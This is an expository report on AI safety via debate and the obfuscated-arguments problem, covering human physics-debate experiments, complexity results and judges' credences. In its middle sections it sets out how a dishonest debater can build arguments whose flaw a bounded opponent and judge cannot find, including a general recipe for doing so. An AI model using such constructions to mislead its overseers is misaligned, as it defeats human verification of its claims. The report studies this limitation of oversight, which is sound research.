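# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of verifying superhuman reasoning

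## Background on limited judges, debate and logical uncertainty

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. One open problem is how overseers should decide whether to accept a conclusion when a system that reasons better than they do gives a justification too long for anyone to read. The hardest case is the obfuscated argument, in which the conclusion is false and nobody can efficiently find the few bad steps. In this report, the *judge* is the person or program that must accept or reject a claim after checking only a small part of the argument for it. The *prover* is the stronger reasoner that argues for the claim.

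*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that has carried out a social science research project. The agent made many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and it was supposed to follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper and its code hard to judge directly. Length alone can also make work hard to judge. A contract is right only if every passage is right, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that having a human carefully read a long contract would take an absurd amount of effort for a single piece of training feedback.

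The difficulty is older than AI. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a layperson hiring a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones. A computer can check some work, such as formal proofs or code with good tests. Debate is meant for the rest, where at least some steps need human judgement.

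### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI to find the first one's errors. Both AIs see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdicts serve as the reward in training. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The scheme assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

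"AI Safety via Debate" first illustrates debate with a disagreement over where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The considerations that bear on the choice form a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters pick their strongest move each time, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

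The structure of a debate is easiest to see when the claim splits cleanly into parts. *Decomposition* means splitting a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and repeating this until each piece is small enough to judge directly. Each final piece is called a *leaf*. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, shown here with eight leaves. Alice claims that four of the numbers from 101 to 108 are prime. The true count is three (101, 103 and 107), but the judge has time to test only one number. In each round, Alice halves the disputed range and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous figure, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

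| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101–104: two; 105–108: two | two; one | 105–108 |
| 2 | 105–106: one; 107–108: one | none; one | 105–106 |
| 3 | 105: prime; 106: not prime | not prime; not prime | 105 |

The judge tests 105, finds that 5 divides it, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the lie elsewhere but couldn't have avoided it, because a false total always has at least one false half. If she had said three at the start and counted honestly, Bob could only have led the judge to a true claim about a single number. The judge only has to check three small additions and test one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes twenty rounds.

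A linear argument can be debated in the same way. Alice states the conclusion she reaches halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference that the judge can check by its logical form. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether people can judge such fragments reliably.

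Bob's effort matters as much as the judge's. A sound leaf is evidence for the rest of the tree only if Bob was trying to find a bad one. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that one debater's win shows that an answer is good only if we assume the other debater raised all the relevant criticisms.

### What a fast judge can settle

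To measure how much a judge can gain from such a game, Irving and colleagues turned to computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can settle the problems in the class called P. If one AI may hand H a solution to check, H can settle the class NP, which includes puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. Now add an opponent and let the two alternate for n moves. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

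∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on until H finds in her favour. When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems of this form make up the class PSPACE. *Interactive Proofs* (Tramèr, 2019) describes these as the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. So a fast judge can settle problems far harder than it could solve alone if both debaters play perfectly. For example, a Go novice who cannot tell which opening move is best can still watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

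Later work further reduced how much the judge has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge has to read. In their construction, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks up only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary logical operations, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three are its output and two inputs. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

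Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, because the formula concerns only which winning replies exist, and Bob has to find them. In the prime game, he must know in every round which half Alice has miscounted. With eight numbers, he can count the primes himself. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. At n = 200 that is about 10³⁰ steps, while the judge still has only two hundred additions to check and a single number to test.

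Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the assumption too strong, which seems right because every real AI system has limits. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to have equal abilities because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But Li and colleagues note that the 2018 protocol can fail even between equally able debaters once both have bounded computing power.

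### Completeness and soundness

Researchers judge a debate protocol by completeness and soundness, two standards borrowed from the theory of proofs. For ordinary written proofs, Vasudevan's *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (2021) defines completeness as "Any true statement has a valid proof" and soundness as "No false statement has a valid proof". In an exchange between a prover and a judge, *completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can win, and *soundness* means that a prover with a false claim cannot expect to win, whatever it tries. Since the judge may choose its questions at random, the usual definition tolerates some error. The judge must accept a true claim at least two-thirds of the time and a false claim at most one-third of the time, and repeating the exchange can make both kinds of error as rare as needed. Tramèr credits the idea to a series of papers from the 1980s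 that culminated in the work of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in 1985.

Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve without the other, because a protocol is complete if the judge accepts everything and sound if the judge rejects everything.

More sensible protocols can fail in the same ways. Suppose Bob leaves the prime game and the judge tests one of the eight numbers at random. An honest Alice always passes, so the protocol is complete. An Alice who lies only about 105 passes seven times in eight, so it is not sound. The judge would need nine such random tests to bring her chance of passing below one-third, while checking every number once takes only eight. At the other extreme, a judge who accepts only arguments short enough to check personally at every step will never accept a falsehood, but will also reject most of what a stronger reasoner has to offer. Incompleteness loses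 true and useful answers, while unsoundness lets false ones through and, in training, rewards the system that gave them.

Li and colleagues call a debate sound if, whenever the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly. If Bob is a real machine, it also matters how much computation he needs to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) include this in their standard by requiring that an honest opponent be able to win, on average, with computational effort comparable to the dishonest prover's.

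### Empirical and logical uncertainty

After ruling on one leaf, a judge still has beliefs about the leaves that nobody tested. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and probability theory does not easily handle credences about unchecked reasoning.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, which a reasoner has because it cannot carry out every deduction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with empirical uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and we cannot remove it by thinking, because somebody has to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, our uncertainty is logical, because the definition of pi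 already fixes the digit and we are unsure only because we haven't done the calculation.

Asked whether that digit is a 7, a sensible person who had not computed it would answer with a credence of about one-tenth. Standard probability theory does not allow this. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then the claim that it is a 7 is a truth of arithmetic, and any statement whatever implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So

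Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(the digit is a 7).

The left side is 1, so the right side must be 1 too. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the denial probability 1 and the claim probability 0. In either case, the probability cannot be one-tenth. We can think of a claim's probability as the total weight of the possible worlds in which it holds. The coin landed the other way in some possible worlds, but pi has the same digits in all of them.

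The theory therefore describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its own beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) regard it as close to the core of classical Bayesian rationality, the tradition in which a rational agent holds credences and revises them by Bayes' theorem. The statistician Leonard Savage noted the odd consequence that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking held that Savage's puzzle applies to all logical consequence. More computing power would not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical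 theory.

One repair is to enforce the law about A and B only after somebody has proved that A implies B, which lets the credence in the digit stay below 1 until someone computes it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the credence should be before the proof arrives. That period is the only one that matters for a judge who will never have time to check most of an argument. Their own answer, logical induction, treats credences as prices in a market.

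The gap would do no harm if the debaters were perfect. If Bob always finds a false leaf when there is one, the judge can infer from a true leaf at the end of the path that all the others are true, without evaluating them. A bounded Bob can miss a false leaf, so his failure to produce one is weaker evidence that none exists, and the judge has to decide how much credence to give the seven numbers that nobody tested.

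## How a flawed argument can hide its flaw

A bounded Bob might miss a false leaf because he wasn't paying attention, and training could make him more careful. But debates between people in 2019 and 2020 revealed a problem that more care does not fix. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard for anyone to find, including the debater.

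### Debates about physics

In these experiments, people played the AIs' role. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

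The debaters were researchers and contractors. In August 2020, Barnes also asked for volunteers who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, and later offered $30 an hour to people willing to train for the honest side. The team recruited judges from online piecework platforms. Their verdicts were often poor, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the team wrote a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly. The physics requirement selected judges who knew little enough physics to stand in for people overseeing a superhuman AI.

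In the earliest debates, the two sides exchanged free text. Dishonest debaters got away with ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them and changing the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. The team then required each debater to break an answer into a few short claims. The opponent objected to particular claims, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim.

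Narrow rounds also let a debater change the meaning of a term between rounds. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together in one round and the ice alone in another, and a judge who looked at a single round would not notice the switch. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved just after the debater wrote the ambiguous words. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to what came later. When the debater is human, a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds can answer instead.

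The team also had to decide who chooses the claim for the next round. Under their rules, a debater could make the choice by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the error lies can do this several times, because reaching the error wins the debate and recovers the lost points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points without finding an error. As Barnes explained to Filan, the rule depends on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, so it doesn't help when they don't know.

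### When neither debater can find the error

Barnes had already run into this problem when she argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, friction aside, both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not point to the bad step. A judge might well prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But debate is meant to let the judge rule on one small claim, and weighing two whole arguments seems much less likely to work in a field the judge doesn't understand.

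The prime-counting game breaks down in the same way once counting is hard for both players. To put numbers on an example from Barnes and colleagues, suppose that Alice and Bob can count primes exactly only in blocks of up to 1,000 numbers. For longer ranges they use a rule of thumb whose errors average out to zero. The disputed range contains about a million blocks, and both players know the true total. Alice claims eight more than that. In each round she estimates the two halves and spreads the excess evenly between them, so neither half looks worse and Bob has to guess which one to dispute. Each guess discards about half of the remaining errors. After three rounds only about one error is left in the disputed range, and the players need seventeen more rounds to reach a single block. Bob's chance of ending at a false block is about 1 in 130,000.

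Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* when a small number of flawed steps make it invalid, it is too large for a simple search to find one of them, and both debaters know that its conclusion is false but not where the flaws are. The honest debater can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes an argument with a single false subclaim, where the opponent can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as a way for the dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws worried her just as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable.

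Judges can't simply reject obfuscated arguments, because some honest arguments look the same to them. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an honest argument is true. But the argument is long and *conjunctive*, meaning that it fails if any single step fails, and it is too big for a random search to turn up an error if there were one. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains an error while admitting to not knowing where.

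Whether Alice or Bob is lying, the judge sees Alice with a complicated argument and Bob insisting that it contains a mistake he can't find. If Alice is lying, almost all of the steps are still correct, so a judge who can check a hundred steps out of a million will nearly always see a hundred correct steps, just as if Bob were lying and the whole argument were correct.

An honest Alice could defend her argument by persuading the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that she cannot do this. She may be unable to because Bob might have missed a flaw, or because she does not know whether he would have found one. She may also know that he would have, but only from long experience with similar arguments, which she cannot convey in a debate.

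Irving and colleagues had already asked in 2018 whether a debater could sneak in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other debater would fail to point out. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often do this in ordinary language, on subjects with no built-in mathematical difficulty.

### A number with hidden factors

The simplest illustration does use mathematics. RSA-2048 is a number 2,048 binary digits long. It is the product of two large primes, and nobody has published them. Suppose that Alice claims it is prime. She picks some smaller number X and argues:

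1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

Bob knows that her conclusion is false, because a test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if an odd number N is prime, then dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

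Bob can therefore be certain that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but to object he has to say which. Alice has chosen X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. If Bob had a reliable way to object for any given X, he could use it to factor RSA-2048. From each answer, he would learn whether there is a factor below X, so he could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range. That factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so 1,024 answers would be enough.

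Alice can make the odds worse for Bob by using more pieces. In the version from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), she cuts the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. With a million intervals, a judge who checks one at random has at most a two-in-a-million chance of catching her, and producing the argument takes her almost no work.

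Bob has a good argument. He states a lemma, says it guarantees that his test correctly identifies composite numbers, and reports the test's result. But Alice can give him the same reply he gives her: she is sure one of his steps is wrong, because her own argument is good, but she can't tell which one. However far they expand their arguments, they arrive at some small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Alice's argument does contain a false statement, but the debate will almost never reach it.

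Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat a real debate. Finding an error in a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring a number of this size, and Bob might be able to convince the judge of that. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof as evidence that there is none, and give little weight to his failure to find a factor. Barnes also told Filan that the proof would not be very long, so a judge might be able to check all of it. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that rest on a computation known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano expect more trouble when the two arguments look alike, and they note that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

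### Splitting a false claim again and again

A second construction, which Barnes and Christiano give in formal logic, doesn't need a recognisably hard computation. Let F be a false claim, and let A ⇒ F mean "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and she claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false. The false one is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise, so Bob can't say which it is without settling whether A is true.

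Alice can defend each of them by the same method. To support A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, she picks C and claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are four cases:

| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
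| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

In every case, exactly one of the four claims is false. If A, B and C are independent and each has even odds, the four cases are equally likely, so each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The method works at any depth because it can split any statement S. Alice picks an uncertain statement P and claims P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both claims are true, since an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If S is false, exactly one claim is false: P ⇒ S when P is true, or (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S when P is false. Repeatedly splitting a false statement therefore doubles the number of leaves each time but leaves only one of them false. After twenty splits there are 1,048,576 leaves. Bob knows that one is false, but his chance of guessing which is less than one in a million.

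The example is artificial because the statements grow longer with every split and nobody can check a leaf without knowing something about A, B or C. It shows how Alice can spread doubt evenly, but a real argument must also end in leaves that a judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for making obfuscated arguments about real subjects. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend, whether or not it is true. She looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false would help her support her answer. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and repeats the procedure as needed.

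Bob would attack the subclaim if he knew it was false, and the step from the subclaim to the answer if he knew it was true. Because he gives the subclaim a 50% chance of being true, he has no reason to prefer either attack, and the flaw stays hidden. After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something that happens to be true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false claim.

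### The argument trees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions, with the honest and the dishonest answer to each subquestion. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. A reader commented under the post that the honest debater in the ball example had doubted every part equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities.

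They also published parts of two honest trees for comparison. These already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. If a conjunctive argument had sixty independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 9%. A dishonest critic can therefore accept each step as very likely and still reject the conclusion.

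To settle so small a disagreement, a judge needs to be extremely confident. The rules could not simply reward whoever came closer to the truth on a given question. If something has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater will look better 98% of the time. The team therefore used a scoring rule under which an accurate probability earns the best score on average. Suppose that the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. Under a logarithmic rule, a judge with credence q favours the honest debater only if

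q · ln(0.999 / 0.96) > (1 − q) · ln(0.04 / 0.001),

which requires q to be above roughly 98.9%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at a leaf, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

The honest tree for a puzzle about three icebergs had another weakness. It already had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf, and the honest debater would probably have lost at one of those nodes. The tree's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available, and would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air. In practice, then, an honest argument can also fail a spot check, which makes it even harder to distinguish from an obfuscated one.

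A tree that does not reflect how anyone reached its conclusion is not necessarily dishonest, because honest debaters often have to depart from their own reasoning too. They may have reached the answer through shortcuts and instincts, which the judge needs them to justify or replace with a longer argument. Length and conjunctive structure do not distinguish dishonest trees either, since honest trees can have both.

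Another suggestion in the discussion was to hold a further debate about whether the argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from a feel for which approaches get messy, gained by solving many physics problems, and that this feel is hard to defend in a debate. Barnes told Filan, for example, that a mechanical argument might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

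Much later work builds on this result, but the experimental evidence for it is thin. When the same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on avoiding obfuscation, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and they suggest that debates are likely to drift towards it in some settings. That fairly describes the puzzle about the pipes, but the three published trees were constructed deliberately. The logical example and the one about factoring show, without any experiment, that obfuscated arguments can exist. It was still unknown how often a debater could produce a convincing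 one on an ordinary subject.

### What debate lost

Before this, the theoretical case for debate had been getting stronger. Cross-examination had expanded the class of problems a fast judge could decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Both results require computationally unbounded debaters. The hope was that real AIs would come close enough by finding clever ways to represent enormous arguments internally and unpacking whichever part the judge needed to see.

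Barnes and Christiano concluded that this had been too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debater can verify with that power. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this limits the judge to the class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin sends one proof, short enough to write out, and Arthur, a fast judge who may toss coins, checks it.

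Debate does work for an argument of that length, because both sides can write out everything in language the judge understands, and the honest debater can quote the sentence that has no support. But the time this takes grows with the length of the argument, and the original hope was that debate could follow a short path through an argument far too long to write. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough computing power to check all the steps could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read both proofs.

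*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example in which an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that make sense only to AIs, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Written out in full, the argument would have a million steps. If Bob can name the bad AI-level step, Alice expands only that one, and the debate covers about 2,000 steps. Otherwise, he has to go through all million steps.

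The loss is smaller for arguments that still hold despite a few errors. If an argument is wrong only when it has many flaws, a random search will find one. Barnes and Christiano say debate can still verify these arguments and ones small enough to search, including some that may be too large for an unaided person to understand. But they believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from concepts that took years to learn and from experience of when those concepts work.

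Barnes and Christiano expected the same limit to affect *iterated amplification*, a related proposal by Christiano. A person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to an AI model, a new model learns to imitate the person and the old model working together, and the process repeats with the new model. The person can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, even though no opponent is trying to deceive anyone. Someone who wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime might ask whether it has a factor in each of a million intervals. A model that can't factor large numbers could answer "no factor here" every time and be right in all but one or two cases, and the person would wrongly conclude that the number is prime. A good decomposition would have given the right answer, but nobody can always tell a good decomposition from a bad one without working through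 the whole tree of subquestions.

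## What credence unchecked steps deserve

A judge who cannot check a whole tree can still test some of its leaves at random. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 leaves, the number produced by ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, and the judge initially gives her conclusion a 50% credence. If the conclusion is true, every leaf is true. If it is false, exactly one leaf is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues idealise obfuscated arguments in much the same way.

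The judge tests n different leaves and finds nothing wrong. Let p be the judge's credence beforehand and L the probability of n clean tests if the conclusion is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence is

p / (p + (1 − p) · L),

which for p = 1/2 is 1 / (1 + L). The first test misses the false leaf with probability 1023/1024, the second then misses it with probability 1022/1023, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator, so L = 1 − n/1024 and the credence is

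1 / (2 − n/1024).

If the judge tests 100 leaves and finds no error, the credence rises from 50% to only 52.6%. After 512 such tests it reaches 66.7%, and the judge would need 911 to reach 90%.

Suppose instead that the conclusion can be false only when about a tenth of the leaves, say 102, are false. Then L is the product of the n fractions 922/1024, 921/1023, 920/1022 and so on, which is about one in 64,000 for a hundred tests.

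| Clean tests | Credence if one false leaf is enough | Credence if it takes 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 51.3% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 52.6% | above 99.99% |
| 512 | 66.7% | above 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | above 99.99% |

A longer argument lowers the judge's credence only in the middle column, where one false leaf is enough to overturn the conclusion. If a wrong conclusion requires only one false leaf in a million, a hundred clean random tests raise the judge's credence from 50% to 50.0025%. If it requires a tenth of the million to be false, the same tests raise it above 99.99%. This arithmetic supports Barnes and Christiano's advice to trust a large argument only when random checks would have found a flaw. An argument's length matters far less than its sensitivity to error, meaning how few false leaves it takes to overturn the conclusion.

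The judge may not know which column applies. Suppose the judge thinks that, if the conclusion is false, one false leaf and 102 false leaves are equally likely. A hundred clean tests then give a credence of about 69%, because they nearly rule out 102 false leaves but would probably miss a single one.

### From the steps to the whole

Bob's credences look strange when he knows that the conclusion is false. He knows that exactly one leaf is false but has no idea which, so each leaf deserves a credence of 1023/1024, or about 99.9%. Someone who saw only these numbers might multiply them together, as one does for independent events, and get

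(1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.37.

The correct probability that all the leaves are true is 0. The leaves aren't independent, because each one that turns out true makes the rest slightly more likely to be false. The lottery paradox has the same structure. In a lottery with 1,024 tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but they can't all lose.

The same credences in the leaves can also be consistent with near-certainty about the whole argument. If all the leaves depend on one shared assumption and are true or false together, the chance that they are all true is 1023/1024. So a credence of 99.9% in every leaf is compatible with any credence in the whole argument from 0 to 99.9%.

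Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, begins with the general form of this problem. If you can see that an argument is valid, and you think, without being sure, that its premises are true, how does that constrain what you should think of the conclusion? Adams and Levine define a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, and state an elementary theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each is false.

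The theorem gives a useful bound for short arguments. If ten premises each have an uncertainty of 0.1%, the conclusion deserves a credence of at least 99%, however the premises depend on one another. But if 1,024 premises each have an uncertainty of 1/1024, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the theorem allows any credence in the conclusion. A judge who collects careful credences for each step of a long argument may therefore still not know how likely its conclusion is.

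The philosopher David Makinson posed the preface paradox in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses it alongside the lottery paradox. An author believes every claim in a carefully researched book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, since all earlier books of this kind did. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. The puzzle mostly goes away if we use credences instead of plain belief. If a book makes 300 independent claims and each deserves 99% credence, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is wrong. But the puzzle about plain belief remains, because it seems that a person who believes each of 300 claims should also believe that they are all true.

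The author's position is coherent, which is useful for a judge to know. Bob's position is also coherent when he accepts every step but rejects the conclusion, so a judge can't hold that against him, whether or not he is honest.

### Conditional credences and scoring rules

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem of dependent steps in their physics debates and changed the rules to address it. Suppose Alice makes two claims, A and B, which together would refute Bob's answer. Bob is confident of his answer for other reasons, so he thinks one of the claims is false, but he can't say which. If he gives each claim 50%, a judge who multiplies them will give Alice a 25% chance of being right. Under the new rule, both debaters must state their credence in each of Alice's claims assuming her earlier claims are true. Bob now gives 50% to A and, assuming A is true, 0% to B. The product is 0, which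 matches his actual credence that both claims are true.

The rule also works for 1,024 leaves. Bob gives the first leaf a credence of 1023/1024, the second 1022/1023 assuming the first is true, and so on down to 1/2 for the second-to-last and 0 for the last. The product after m leaves is 1 − m/1024, which reaches 0 at the last leaf, as it should.

But this doesn't help Bob win. He gives the last leaf a credence of 0 only on the assumption that the other 1,023 are true, and that assumption is false unless the last leaf is the bad one. If the judge tests the last leaf, it will turn out true 1,023 times in 1,024. Mathematical leaves raise a further problem because the assumption may be provably false, and standard probability theory doesn't define credences conditional on a provably false statement. This is one of the gaps that formal theories of logical uncertainty try to fill.

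The other repair is the scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, known as a *proper scoring rule*. Its effect is easiest to see on the debater who claims 99.99% for something that deserves 98%, and who looks better than an honest opponent in 98% of rounds. Under the logarithmic rule, each debater scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be the case. Over a hundred typical rounds, the overconfident debater gains

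98 × ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 2.0

from the rounds where the claim was true, and loses

2 × ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 10.6

from the two where it was false. The honest debater finishes well ahead after losing 98 rounds. Barnes and Christiano accordingly proposed training debaters to maximise their expected score and not their chance of winning.

In a real debate the scores depend on the judge's verdicts, and for an argument with 1,024 leaves the judge needs far more than the 99% confidence required for the physics trees. If an honest Alice correctly puts the chance of error at a leaf at one in a million and a dishonest Bob puts it at one in 1,024, Alice does better on average only if the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf in fewer than about one in 7,000 verdicts. If the judge makes this mistake more often, Alice learns to understate her confidence. Barnes and Christiano include both repairs in their rules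 but say that the rules still do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Hume on long demonstrations

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that a long chain of reasoning deserves less than certainty even when every rule in it is infallible, because the people who apply the rules make mistakes. He thought reasoners should keep "a kind of history of all the instances" in which their understanding went right or wrong, and trust a new result accordingly. He concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", and that the probability is lower for more intricate questions.

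Hume supported this by observing that mathematicians don't fully trust a new proof at first. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, more so when their friends approve, and is highest once scholars generally agree. He also observed that merchants with long accounts rely less on the accountant's skill than on how the accounts are laid out. He then argued that any long sum can be broken into additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts". Since nobody claims certainty about a long total, he doubted that even the small additions were quite certain.

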